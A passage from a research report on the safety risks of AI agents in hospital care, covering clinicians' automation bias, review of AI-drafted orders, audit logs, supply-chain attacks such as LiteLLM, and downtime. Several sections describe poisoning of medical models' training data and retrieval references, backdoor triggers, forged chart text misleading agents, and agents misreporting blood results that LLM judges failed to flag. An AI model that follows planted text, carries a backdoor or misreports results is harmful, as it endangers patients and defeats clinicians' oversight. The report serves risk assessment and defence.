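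A warning's design greatly affects whether it stops a prescription. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study at one specialist hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. Doctors also take narrow warnings more seriously. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts that appear only when a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts overall and 14% of those for hospital inpatients.

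### How clinicians respond to wrong AI advice

The doctor who signs an agent's draft is supposed to catch what the agent misses. The main threat to this check is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on the abilities and failings of such models. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. This difference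 is averaged over all six cases, so if the sound advice worked equally well in both groups, the gap on the three flawed cases was about twice as large. The gap appeared even though the physicians were free to ignore the model, and only about 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

Wrong advice is harder to resist when it seems to come with evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions, but in 48 decisions the physician had been right and the model was wrong. In those cases, physicians kept their own answer 23 of 25 times when they thought none of the sources supported the model, and 8 of 23 times when they thought at least one did.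 The groups are small, and some physicians may have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, a forged letter in a chart would look like this kind of support.

Other studies found weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI output overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That percentage is not comparable with the 15 of 23 physicians who gave up a right answer in the dermatology study, because the 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real consultations, where notes by physicians with the chatbot's help were indistinguishable from notes by those without it. This is good evidence against wholesale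 copying, but the trial did not deliberately give physicians wrong advice, so it did not test whether they would have spotted it.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Cues about the model's reliability may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such cues on 72 physicians. Those who saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, averaged from three models, scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the answers alone.

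### The time it takes to review a draft

Patient messages are the best-studied example of AI drafts in daily use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 staff at a New York health system for ten months, during which patients sent more than 55,000 messages, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never received a reply, which gave staff more to read. The study also found a 7% saving in response time, or about 20 seconds a reply, as reported in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. The time spent reviewing and editing drafts may cancel out that saving.

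*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all the drafts needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent.

Clinicians seem to discard the worst drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians used and 0.69 in the rest. But subtle failures of reasoning, such as not telling a patient to seek more urgent care, made up a larger share of the errors in the used drafts than in the others. An attacker who wanted a message to get past review would likewise need text that reads well but leaves out something important.

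Doctors have to go back to the chart to catch such errors. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes an accountability paradox, in which a doctor who answers for a document has to verify all of it even when the AI is nearly always right. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing the text by hand, but it introduced errors.

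### An illustrative calculation

The expected number of wrong orders that reach patients is a simple product:

orders × share affected by misleading text × chance that the text misleads the agent × chance that each later check misses the error

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose an agent drafts 500,000 drug orders a year, one in 1,000 concerns a chart with misleading text that bears on the order, and the text misleads the agent 30% of the time. The agent would then draft 150 wrong orders a year. If the software misses half of them, and the doctor, pharmacist and nurse miss 30%, 30% and 90% of those that reach them, about six wrong orders a year (150 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9) would get past all four checks.

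Multiplying these chances assumes that the checks fail independently. If the doctor and the pharmacist both work from the agent's altered summary, they will tend to miss the same orders. If each still misses only 30% of errors but they are always the same errors, the pharmacist catches nothing the doctor missed, and 20 wrong orders get through. The summary may also make each reviewer miss more errors. If both now miss the same 65%, the rate at which the dermatology physicians gave up right answers that a source seemed to contradict, 44 get through. And if the agent has written the false value into the coded fields that the software reads, the software misses every error too.

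| What the reviewers rely on | Software misses | Doctor and pharmacist both miss | Wrong orders reaching patients per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sources, independent errors | 50% | 9% | 6 |
| Separate sources, errors that coincide 2.1 times as often as chance predicts | 50% | 19% | 13 |
| The same altered summary, each missing 30% | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| The same altered summary, each missing 65% | 50% | 65% | 44 |
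| The same altered summary, with the false value also in the coded fields | 100% | 65% | 88 |

The factor of 2.1 comes from a worked example, also hypothetical, in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026). A clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and a model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%. Some cases are hard for everyone, which is enough to make errors coincide more often than they would if independent.

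Showing one reviewer the other's answer makes the problem worse. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model repeated all of a clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first. They want hospitals to measure the overlap on their own cases before buying a tool. They know of no hospital that has published this measurement for its own clinicians and model, so the row that applies to any real hospital is unknown.

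### Shutdowns and silent errors

Even the 88 wrong orders in the last row would be hard to find. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* cites recent prescribing error rates of 8.9% in England and 7.5% in Scotland. At the lower rate, 500,000 orders would already contain 37,500 ordinary errors, many of them trivial or caught in time. Each of the 88 would affect one patient who was already ill. If the man on gentamicin went into kidney failure, his doctors could attribute it to the infection, his earlier kidney disease or the drug's known side effects.

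In a ransomware attack, by contrast, staff know within hours that something is wrong, and the danger falls as the systems come back. Investigators can study everyone who was in the hospital during those weeks. The toll may well be higher, judging by the rise in deaths among Medicare patients, whereas many of the wrong orders in the calculation would do no lasting damage.

A false allergy can also outlast a shutdown, because it stays in the chart until someone questions it, and by then other hospitals may have copies. Backups are less useful against silent tampering than against ransomware, where a hospital can restore the last good copy of its records. After tampering, the hospital has to work out when the first false entry appeared, and restoring a copy from before that date would erase every genuine entry made since.

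### What audit logs show

Tracing a silent error starts with the EHR's audit log, which typically records which account opened or changed a record, and when. If the agent works under a doctor's login, the log puts the doctor's name on everything the agent does, including opening charts the doctor never opened. An investigator cannot tell from such a log whether a person or a program entered an allergy. This matters both for repairing the error and for assigning blame, since Kahl and colleagues write that a physician who acts on a wrong summary would be liable for it.

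A separate account for the agent would show who made the entry, but to learn why, an investigator also needs the text that the agent had read. Ghafouri's experiment gives some idea of how much that text helps. Six models acted as judges and tried to tell faulty runs from correct ones, with a score of 1 for flagging every faulty run and none of their correct counterparts. Judges who saw the agent's requests and the EHR's responses scored 0.39 higher than judges who saw only the requests. The gain was 0.64 for misreported blood results, because a judge cannot recognise a false value without seeing the true one. Adding the agent's reasoning to the record did not improve the overall score, and it lowered detection of misreported results by 0.18.

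Even with the full record, a majority of the judges flagged only 35% of the misreported results. In nine of 40 verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge detected that the reported value contradicted the chart but still labeled the run safe. The six judges together were barely better than the best one alone, since they mostly made the same mistakes. A hospital that searched its logs this way would also get mostly false alarms. If 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be right. If 150 in 500,000 were faulty, as in the illustrative calculation, about one warning in 100 would be right.

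Complete logs are technically possible. *PhysicianBench* stores every model response, tool request and result for each run. A hospital that did the same would create a second copy of much of its patients' charts, and would have to protect that copy as carefully as the original.

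## Compromise through suppliers of models, software and data

Audit logs, drug warnings and the agent depend on software and services that a hospital gets from other organisations. A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches the hospital through one of these suppliers. The hospital installs an altered update or connects to an altered service in the course of normal work, so the attacker doesn't need to forge a letter or steal a nurse's password.

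### The chain behind one agent

The agent that drafts the gentamicin order depends on at least six outside parties. The EHR vendor's software holds the man's blood results and the order form. A connector carries the agent's requests to the EHR and returns the results. The agent's program contains open-source packages, pieces of code that anyone can download and reuse. The program sends each prompt to a model that another company runs, and it may look up the dose rule for poor kidney function in a library of medical references. A cloud host supplies the computers for some or all of this.

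| Link | What a compromise could change | What stops if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The agent's choices at every hospital that uses the model; the provider also receives the chart text in each prompt, which could leak | The agent's work, while the EHR keeps running |
| EHR vendor | The chart, the automatic warnings and the orders | Charts, ordering and the barcode match at the bedside |
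| Connector | Blood results on their way to the model, and draft orders on their way back | The agent's access to the chart |
| Open-source packages | Anything the agent's program can do, including the use of its passwords and access keys | The program, while staff remove the bad package |
| Retrieved references | The advice for every patient to whom the altered entry applies | Current guidance, which leaves the model with what it learned in training |
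| Cloud host | Potentially everything on its machines, including the logs | Whatever the hospital keeps there, which may include the EHR |

The danger of a compromise depends partly on whether the doctor and pharmacist rely on the same compromised component as the agent. If an altered connector gives the model a normal creatinine value when the patient's is raised, the EHR still shows the raised value, and a pharmacist who opens the blood results will see it. A value altered in the EHR itself would mislead both the agent and the pharmacist.

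A hospital signs a contract with its EHR vendor and can ask about security, but it usually has no contract with the maintainers of an open-source package and may not know that a product it bought contains one. Tools that staff install themselves add suppliers that the hospital has never examined. Geller (2026), in *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools as shadow AI leads to breaches*, reports that healthcare security teams are stretched too thin to monitor all the new technology.

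### The Change Healthcare attack

The largest supplier attack on American healthcare, which did not involve AI, hit Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Change is a clearinghouse, which passes bills from hospitals and pharmacies to insurers and returns the replies. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024), it handles 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three patient records. Many of these transactions happen before treatment, such as when a pharmacy checks that a patient's insurance covers a drug or a hospital asks an insurer to approve a scan.

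In February 2024, a ransomware group known as ALPHV or BlackCat got into Change's systems with stolen login details. The server it used did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, according to Fierce Healthcare's *100M people impacted by massive Change Healthcare cyberattack*. CyberInsider reports that the attackers moved through the network for nine days and copied data before they set off the ransomware. Change therefore lost the confidentiality of its data before it lost the availability of its services on 21 February.

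From that day, hospitals and pharmacies lost access to much of Change's service for checking insurance, processing prescriptions, sending bills and receiving payment. The AHA surveyed all US hospitals between 9 and 12 March and received answers from nearly 1,000. Of these, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, and nearly 40% reported that patients had difficulty getting care because insurers' approvals were delayed.

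Financial problems were more widespread. The attack affected the finances of 94% of the hospitals, and more than half called the effect significant or serious. AHA (2024) reports that more than 80% had trouble with cash flow and that nearly 60% of those, or about half of all the hospitals that answered, were losing $1 million or more in revenue a day. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2025) explains that healthcare providers count on regular insurance payments to cover wages and supplies, so a long outage at a billing company left them short of cash.

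These figures show how widely the attack affected hospitals, but they are weak evidence of how much it harmed patients. Only about one in six US hospitals answered, and those in trouble had more reason to do so. The AHA also lobbies for hospitals and had an interest in making the damage clear to the government. The survey counted hospitals rather than patients, so a hospital with one delayed scan could give the same answer as one with hundreds of missed treatments. It did not measure death rates, as Neprash and colleagues did for hospitals whose own systems went down. Doctors whose hospitals depended on Change still had their charts, and most of the likely harm came from delays in getting drugs or approvals.

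### Counting the stolen records

Change took 17 months to settle on how many people's data the attackers had taken. HHS, the US health department, explains that the first breach report, filed on 19 July 2024, gave a figure of 500 only because that is the smallest number that puts a breach on the public list. Change raised the figure to 100 million in October 2024 and 190 million in January 2025. *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a spokesperson's final total of about 192.7 million people, more than half the US population.

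The stolen data included diagnoses, medicines, test results and images, along with payment details and Social Security numbers, according to the notification letter that Krebs on Security (2024) describes. Change said it knew of no misuse and had not found whole databases of medical records in the stolen data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth estimates 190M people impacted by Change Healthcare cyberattack*. The company's knowledge of misuse is limited, however, because a person whose diagnosis reaches an employer may never find out where it came from.

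Hospitals remain responsible for telling their patients about a breach at a supplier, although they can ask the supplier to do it. HHS says a supplier has up to 60 days after discovering a breach to notify the affected hospitals. Change's first report came almost five months after the attack, and HHS agreed not to start the hospitals' own deadline until they had the information they needed. A hospital whose agent sends chart text to a model provider or through a connector would have the same problem, and could go on using a leaking service for weeks before learning which patients were affected.

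The AHA has also said, in an article looking back at 2025, that more than 80% of stolen patient records did not come from hospitals. The article attributes the pattern to Change "and other recent cyberattacks", but gives neither the period covered nor the total number of records. The figure is a share of stolen records, not of attacks, and the sources other than hospitals include health plans, doctors' practices and government agencies as well as suppliers.

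Change probably accounts for a large part of the 80% figure. In May 2026, the AHA put the number of people affected by reported hacking since 2020 at 574 million, which must count many Americans more than once. Change's 192.7 million would be about a third of that. If the 80% applied to the whole period, removing Change would lower it to about 70%, so most stolen records would still have come from outside hospitals.

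### When many hospitals share a supplier

Suppliers often hold data and provide services for many hospitals, so an attack on one supplier can affect all the hospitals it serves. The AHA calls this the "ransomware blast radius". The London hospitals that used Synnovis lost blood testing in this way. According to another AHA account, the damage a hospital suffered from the Change Healthcare attack varied with its cash reserves, how much it relied on Change and whether it had other vendors.

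In the AHA survey, 67% of hospitals said it was difficult or very difficult to switch to another clearinghouse. Staff found workarounds, but 81% of hospitals rated these as only somewhat successful and 11% as unsuccessful. A backup supplier helps only if the hospital has already connected to it and tested the connection.

Epic's 43.7% share of the acute-care hospital market and Change's one in three patient records measure different things, and the two companies' systems also fail differently. Change ran a central service, so when it stopped, every customer lost the service. A health system normally runs its own installation of Epic, and ransomware in one installation does not lock the others. These separate installations still share software updates, though, and hospitals that use the same vendor's AI features or connector catalogue also share those. Where the vendor hosts the records itself,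 the installations may share computers too.

A failure that reached all of Epic's customers would also do more damage in the wards than the Change attack did, because hospitals would lose charts and drug checks rather than payments and approvals. Replacing an EHR typically takes more than a year, so hospitals could not resolve the emergency by switching to another system.

Separate installations can fail together if they receive the same faulty update. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, found network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data, or about one in three. Of the nearly 1,100 internet-based services they examined, 239 were directly related to patient care. They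 recorded which services went down at the time of the update, but not how many patients waited longer or did worse. The outage was not caused by an attack, but an attacker who controlled such an update could have reached the same computers and chosen what the update did.

Some attackers want to destroy systems rather than collect a ransom. In 2026 Handala, a pro-Iranian group, claimed responsibility for a destructive malware attack on Stryker, a large maker of medical equipment. According to the AHA, the US Department of Justice says Iran's intelligence ministry controls the group. Such attackers have no reason to restore service after a payment, so hospitals cannot count on a supplier to recover quickly even if it is willing to pay.

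### Compromised AI packages and connectors

The best-documented compromise of an AI package in 2026 involved LiteLLM, open-source software that lets a program use many companies' language models through a single interface. A hospital or its supplier could use it to connect an agent to several models. To do this, LiteLLM holds the access keys for those models, and it often runs where other keys are stored.

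On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a free program that developers use to scan software for security flaws. A group called TeamPCP stole login details through Trivy and used them to reach other projects, including LiteLLM. The malicious versions collected passwords and keys from the computers of users who had only installed an update to a trusted package.

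NHS Digital, in an alert to England's health service, says the malicious versions went up at 10:39 and PyPI quarantined them at 13:38. Other estimates of how long they were available range from 40 minutes to more than six hours. Even a short period was enough for companies to download them, because many build and test their software with automated systems that download packages throughout the day.

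Researchers disagree about how much the attackers took. The security company CloudSEK estimated that more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated build runs may have been exposed. Hudson Rock, another security company, found a 153-gigabyte archive linked to 2,488 business domains, while a different report put the stolen material at 195 terabytes. These figures describe exposed credentials, and an affected organisation did not necessarily suffer a break-in afterwards.

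Security Affairs' *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack* names healthcare among the three most affected sectors and lists Elevance Health, a large US health insurer, among the owners of compromised accounts on GitHub, a website where developers store code. This is evidence that the theft reached the insurer's code, but not that anyone entered its systems or saw its members' records.

Stolen credentials can cause damage long after the malicious package is removed. *Supply Chain Attack*, an article on the same campaign, reports that the Trivy compromise led to the theft of about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account. TechRadar found that some of the credentials taken through LiteLLM still worked nearly five months later. If one of them had given access to a hospital agent's EHR connector, the hospital would have had to revoke and replace that credential as well as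 remove LiteLLM.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that they used stolen access tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them. The approval step gave no protection because the attackers controlled it too. A hospital would have a similar weakness if it let an agent approve its own orders under a doctor's login.

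Attackers are also targeting connectors. The security company Wiz set up decoy AI services and recorded who attacked them. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attempts to exploit flaws in the part of LiteLLM that connects agents to tools through MCP. These flaws let an outsider bypass the login or run commands. The decoys had no real users, so the results show that attackers are looking for such systems but not how often they succeed. Wiz, which sells protection for cloud systems, says one such compromise can expose the services and credentials behind the connection.

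Attackers have also targeted medical AI software. In November 2026, Amazon reported that hackers linked to China had used AI agents to find and exploit a flaw in MONAI Label, software for marking up medical images (Kovacs, 2026). The flaw was a zero-day, meaning no fix existed when the attackers began using it. Hospitals cannot protect themselves from such flaws by updating promptly, and AI agents that find them cheaply could make less common software, including medical software, worth attacking.

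### Data poisoning

A compromised package can steal or change something as soon as it runs, while data poisoning works more slowly, by altering the material a model learns from. Unlike a forged letter in a chart, which misleads an agent only when the agent reads it, poisoned training data change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The effect therefore reaches every hospital that uses the model and remains after the poisoned documents are gone from the internet.

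Attackers can use poisoning to teach a model false facts. They can also implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so tests that lack the trigger don't reveal it.

In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues tested how false medical facts in training data affect language models. They used The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, The Pile mentions these topics more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, replaced some of the genuine text with them and trained models on the altered copies.

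In the first tests, the researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the training text on one of the three fields. The resulting models gave more false information about the chosen topics and more harmful answers about other medical subjects. The researchers then replaced less text. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that, with false claims about vaccines, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

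The increase is modest and does not measure harm to patients. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, notes that the harmful answers came from prompts designed to provoke them. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers were wrong at the lowest poisoning dose, but that is the total error rate, not the increase caused by the poisoning.

The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital comparing those scores would have had no reason to prefer a clean model. Changing the prompts and training the models further did not remove the problem. The researchers instead built a program that checks a model's statements against a database of known relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical terms. NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, reports that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content. About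 one in five of its warnings was a false alarm, and that share would rise in a hospital where harmful answers were rarer.

OpenAI and Meta had already trained GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, so the researchers could not have poisoned them, although NYU Langone's summary gives the impression that they did. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the number of articles needed grows in proportion to the amount of training data.

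*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that this is not true of backdoors. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents compromised every size of model to a similar degree, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The two studies can both be right, because a false claim about vaccines has to compete with many accurate pages on the subject, and a bigger collection contains more of them. A backdoor's trigger can be a phrase that appears nowhere else, so no amount of clean text contradicts it. But the main backdoor in the experiment only made models produce gibberish, and a subtle change to drug doses might be harder to implant.

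In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues applied such results to hospitals. They reviewed 41 security studies and wrote eight hypothetical attack scenarios. In one, an attacker poisons a medical model at the company that makes it, and hospitals adapt the model to their own use without removing the backdoor. The paper mixes laboratory results with estimates, and the two deserve very different weight.

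| Statement in the paper | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough, with success rates typically of 60% or more | Laboratory experiments by other researchers |
| One dishonest institution can implant a backdoor in a model that several institutions train together | Simulations |
| Hospitals would commonly need 6 to 12 months to notice, and sometimes years | The researchers' own estimate |
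| A poisoned vendor model could reach 50 to 200 institutions and stay hidden for more than a year | A hypothetical scenario |
| Comparing answers from several vendors' models could expose the poisoned one | A proposal that nobody has tested for this purpose |

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from non-medical data. The paper labels one group of experiments "Clinical documentation and diagnosis", but they used standard collections of general text. The experiments listed under medical imaging mostly used everyday photographs, with some medical images. These experiments show that models of a type hospitals use can be vulnerable, but they do not measure how often an attacker could poison a product that a vendor trained on data it selected itself. Abtahi and colleagues say that none of the eight scenarios describes a documented incident.

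An attacker can also poison the references that an agent looks up, without changing the model. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this on models that read medical images and retrieve related material. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, correctly answered 67% of yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays with no references, and 90% with clean ones. With poisoned references, its accuracy fell to 78% or 80%, depending on the search method. On a set of bowel tissue images, its accuracy was 47% with no references, 93% with clean ones, and 78% or 71% with poisoned ones.

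In both tests, the model did better with poisoned references than with none. A hospital that tested its agent with and without the reference library could conclude that the library was helping and miss that someone had altered it. It would need to compare the result with the agent's accuracy using the clean library, and a newly bought library comes with no such record. Poisoned references are easier to repair than a poisoned model, since the hospital can delete the bad entries without waiting for the supplier to train a new model.

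### When the model changes and the hospital does not retest it

Even without an attack, a supplier can change an agent's behaviour by replacing the model behind it. Model providers usually let customers stay on a specific version for a limited time. But the hospital's contract may be with an EHR or AI scribe vendor, which chooses the version and may change it without telling the hospital. The agent's name, screens and permissions stay the same.

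When a supplier replaces a model, the hospital's test results apply to a model it no longer uses. The newer model may resist attacks better but do less useful work, like GPT-5.5, which refused most of the questions that came with a poisoned document in the *MPIB* tests. If a hospital received such a change overnight, doctors might find that the agent had stopped helping with some patients and not know why.

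Replacing an agent's model can change its answers on any task. The new model may read scanned pages more accurately but leave out the units from potassium results, and the pharmacist would not learn about the missing units from a description of the update. Conventional software updates can also go wrong, but their developers can usually list the functions they changed and test those.

Small changes in error rates are hard to detect, even with testing. Suppose an update doubles the share of dangerous drafts from 1% to 2%. In a test of 100 cases, the hospital would expect one dangerous draft from the old version and two from the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, it would need about 2,300 separate cases for each version. If a hospital that drafts 500,000 drug orders a year missed the change,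 staff would have to catch 5,000 more dangerous drafts a year. Even a larger test would not reveal a backdoor unless it happened to include the trigger.

Without a record of which model produced each draft, staff who later noticed more wrong doses could not tell whether the update was responsible. The CrowdStrike failure was easy to date because computers crashed, but a silent model update might show up only as a gradual rise in corrections by pharmacists, who could blame it on busy wards or new junior doctors.

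Refusing updates is also unsafe. WannaCry infected NHS organisations that had not updated their computers. A hospital that keeps an old model while it tests the new one also keeps the old model's known weaknesses. If the provider withdraws the old model before testing is finished, the hospital may have to choose between an untested agent and none.

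## Working without the systems when agents are part of care

When a hospital loses an agent or switches it off, staff go back to doing its work by hand, on paper if the EHR has also failed. Hospitals have long had written procedures for EHR outages, and researchers have studied how those procedures go wrong. None of the studies below involved an agent, but they show what happens when clinicians suddenly lose software they use all day.

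### How a hospital runs on paper

Someone first has to declare downtime, which is hard because the extent of a failure is often unclear at first. AMC PSO's *Patient Safety Guidance for Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2017), from a patient-safety organisation linked to Harvard's teaching hospitals, includes a hospital vice-president's account of a power line that melted under a concrete floor. Backup batteries kept parts of the network running, and staff took 30 minutes to realise how serious the failure was. Massachusetts General Hospital pages a small group of managers, who confer within 10 minutes and decide whether to call out a larger team. The announcement has to reach the wards by a route that doesn't depend on the hospital's network, such as mobile phones. If some clinicians stay logged in after others have moved to paper, a patient can end up with orders in two places.

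Staff then look up their patients in a read-only copy of the EHR, which they can print from. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a US government safety guide, recommends updating the copy at least hourly and testing it weekly. Even a good copy is missing anything that happened after the last update, such as a dose that a nurse gave 20 minutes before the failure. Staff may also be unable to open the part they need. A pharmacist who helped with the AMC PSO guidance logged on to the pharmacy's backup computer and found that pharmacists could not see laboratory results on it, which they need to adjust doses for patients with poor kidney function. Without those results, the gentamicin patient would have lost the check that protects him. During a cyberattack there may be no copy, because the hospital has to shut everything down.

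Doctors write new orders on paper, and ONC advises every ward to keep enough forms for at least eight hours. Handwritten orders have to be transcribed, a step that electronic ordering had removed, and no software checks them. A nurse quoted by AMC PSO described a patient with a blood clot who was taking a lipid-lowering drug at home. During a downtime, a doctor ordered the blood thinner Coumadin, and no alert warned that the home drug strengthens its effect. Blood tests were also slower than usual, and the patient bled internally.

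Copying existing prescriptions onto paper also causes errors. During an unplanned outage at a London hospital, staff copied electronic prescriptions to paper drug charts. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019), in *A review of prescribing & administration errors*, compared the charts of 47 intensive-care patients with the electronic originals. They found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy, although pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts.

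Test results travel by phone, fax or runner, a member of staff who carries paper between departments. In 2016 ransomware shut down every system at a 300-bed hospital on the US East Coast for about 48 hours, and staff needed another 48 to restore them one by one. *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2019) compares the laboratory's paper records from those days with normal operation a year earlier. Tests took 20 minutes (62%) longer on average, and a magnesium test took 36 minutes longer. These figures cover only the time until the analysis was finished. Laboratory staff rarely wrote down when a result reached the doctor, and those interviewed described total delays of several hours.

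Results can also go to the wrong patient. At one hospital the label printer was down, so staff sent unlabelled blood tubes to the laboratory in a bag with a single handwritten label, according to AMC PSO. A nurse caught the mix-up only because his patient had not had any blood drawn. He did not report it because he thought such mistakes were inevitable when the computer was down.

Most statistics on downtime errors come from reports like the one he didn't file. In *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*, Davis describes a study that found 76 incidents linked to downtime in three years of safety reports at a large health system. Laboratory work accounted for about half and medication for 14.5%. In 46% of the incidents, either the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff had not followed it. The true number of incidents is certainly higher. Another hospital lost both its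 EHR and its reporting system in an eight-hour outage and took three days to learn that a patient had received the wrong drug.

The last stage is re-entry, when staff type the paper orders, doses and results into the restored EHR and reconcile them with the data already there. Re-entry introduces its own errors, which matter more when an agent will read the record.

The harm from downtime varies widely. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review, cites a comparison in which patients exposed to downtime had operations that took 10% longer and postoperative stays that were 4% longer. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, interviewed 16 staff at an English hospital that had lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks. The hospital recorded no harm to patients,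 but staff disagreed strongly about how close they had come to a serious incident. Most had relied on informal workarounds even though formal guidance existed. The rise in deaths during ransomware attacks is at the severe end of the range.

### Four ways to lose an agent

Hospitals wrote these procedures for one kind of failure, the loss of the EHR. Agents add three more, and each leaves staff with different things to work with.

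| Failure | What staff still have | Who notices | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EHR is down | Paper and, at best, a read-only copy | Everyone | Orders without automatic warnings, and late or misdirected results |
| The agent or its model provider is down | The full EHR, including its warnings | Everyone who uses the agent | More work than staff have time for, and half-finished drafts |
| The agent runs on stale or partial data | Everything, as far as they can tell | Possibly nobody | Plausible drafts based on old results |
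| The hospital disconnects the agent to contain an attack | The full EHR, unless that is disconnected too | Everyone | The extra work, plus earlier drafts that may be wrong |

The second failure happened on a large scale on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT for about half an hour from 10:43 US Eastern time, when many hospital doctors are on their rounds. Claude's outage ended at 12:16 and affected both Anthropic's website and the interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models. Some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours.

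Switching to a second provider may not cover such an outage, because on that morning the second and third choices were failing too. Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, traced its outage to a data centre in Memphis and apologised to other companies that use the centre. Nobody has confirmed a common cause for the three outages, but a hospital with two providers may not know whether both depend on the same data centre. Switching also means the agent runs on a different model, possibly one the hospital has never tested.

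Many clinicians could already lose the same tool at once. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic health system that gave AI scribes to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025. *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned* (Bruce, 2026) reports that 48% of clinicians at Stanford Health Care had taken up AI scribes, when executives had expected 30% by then.

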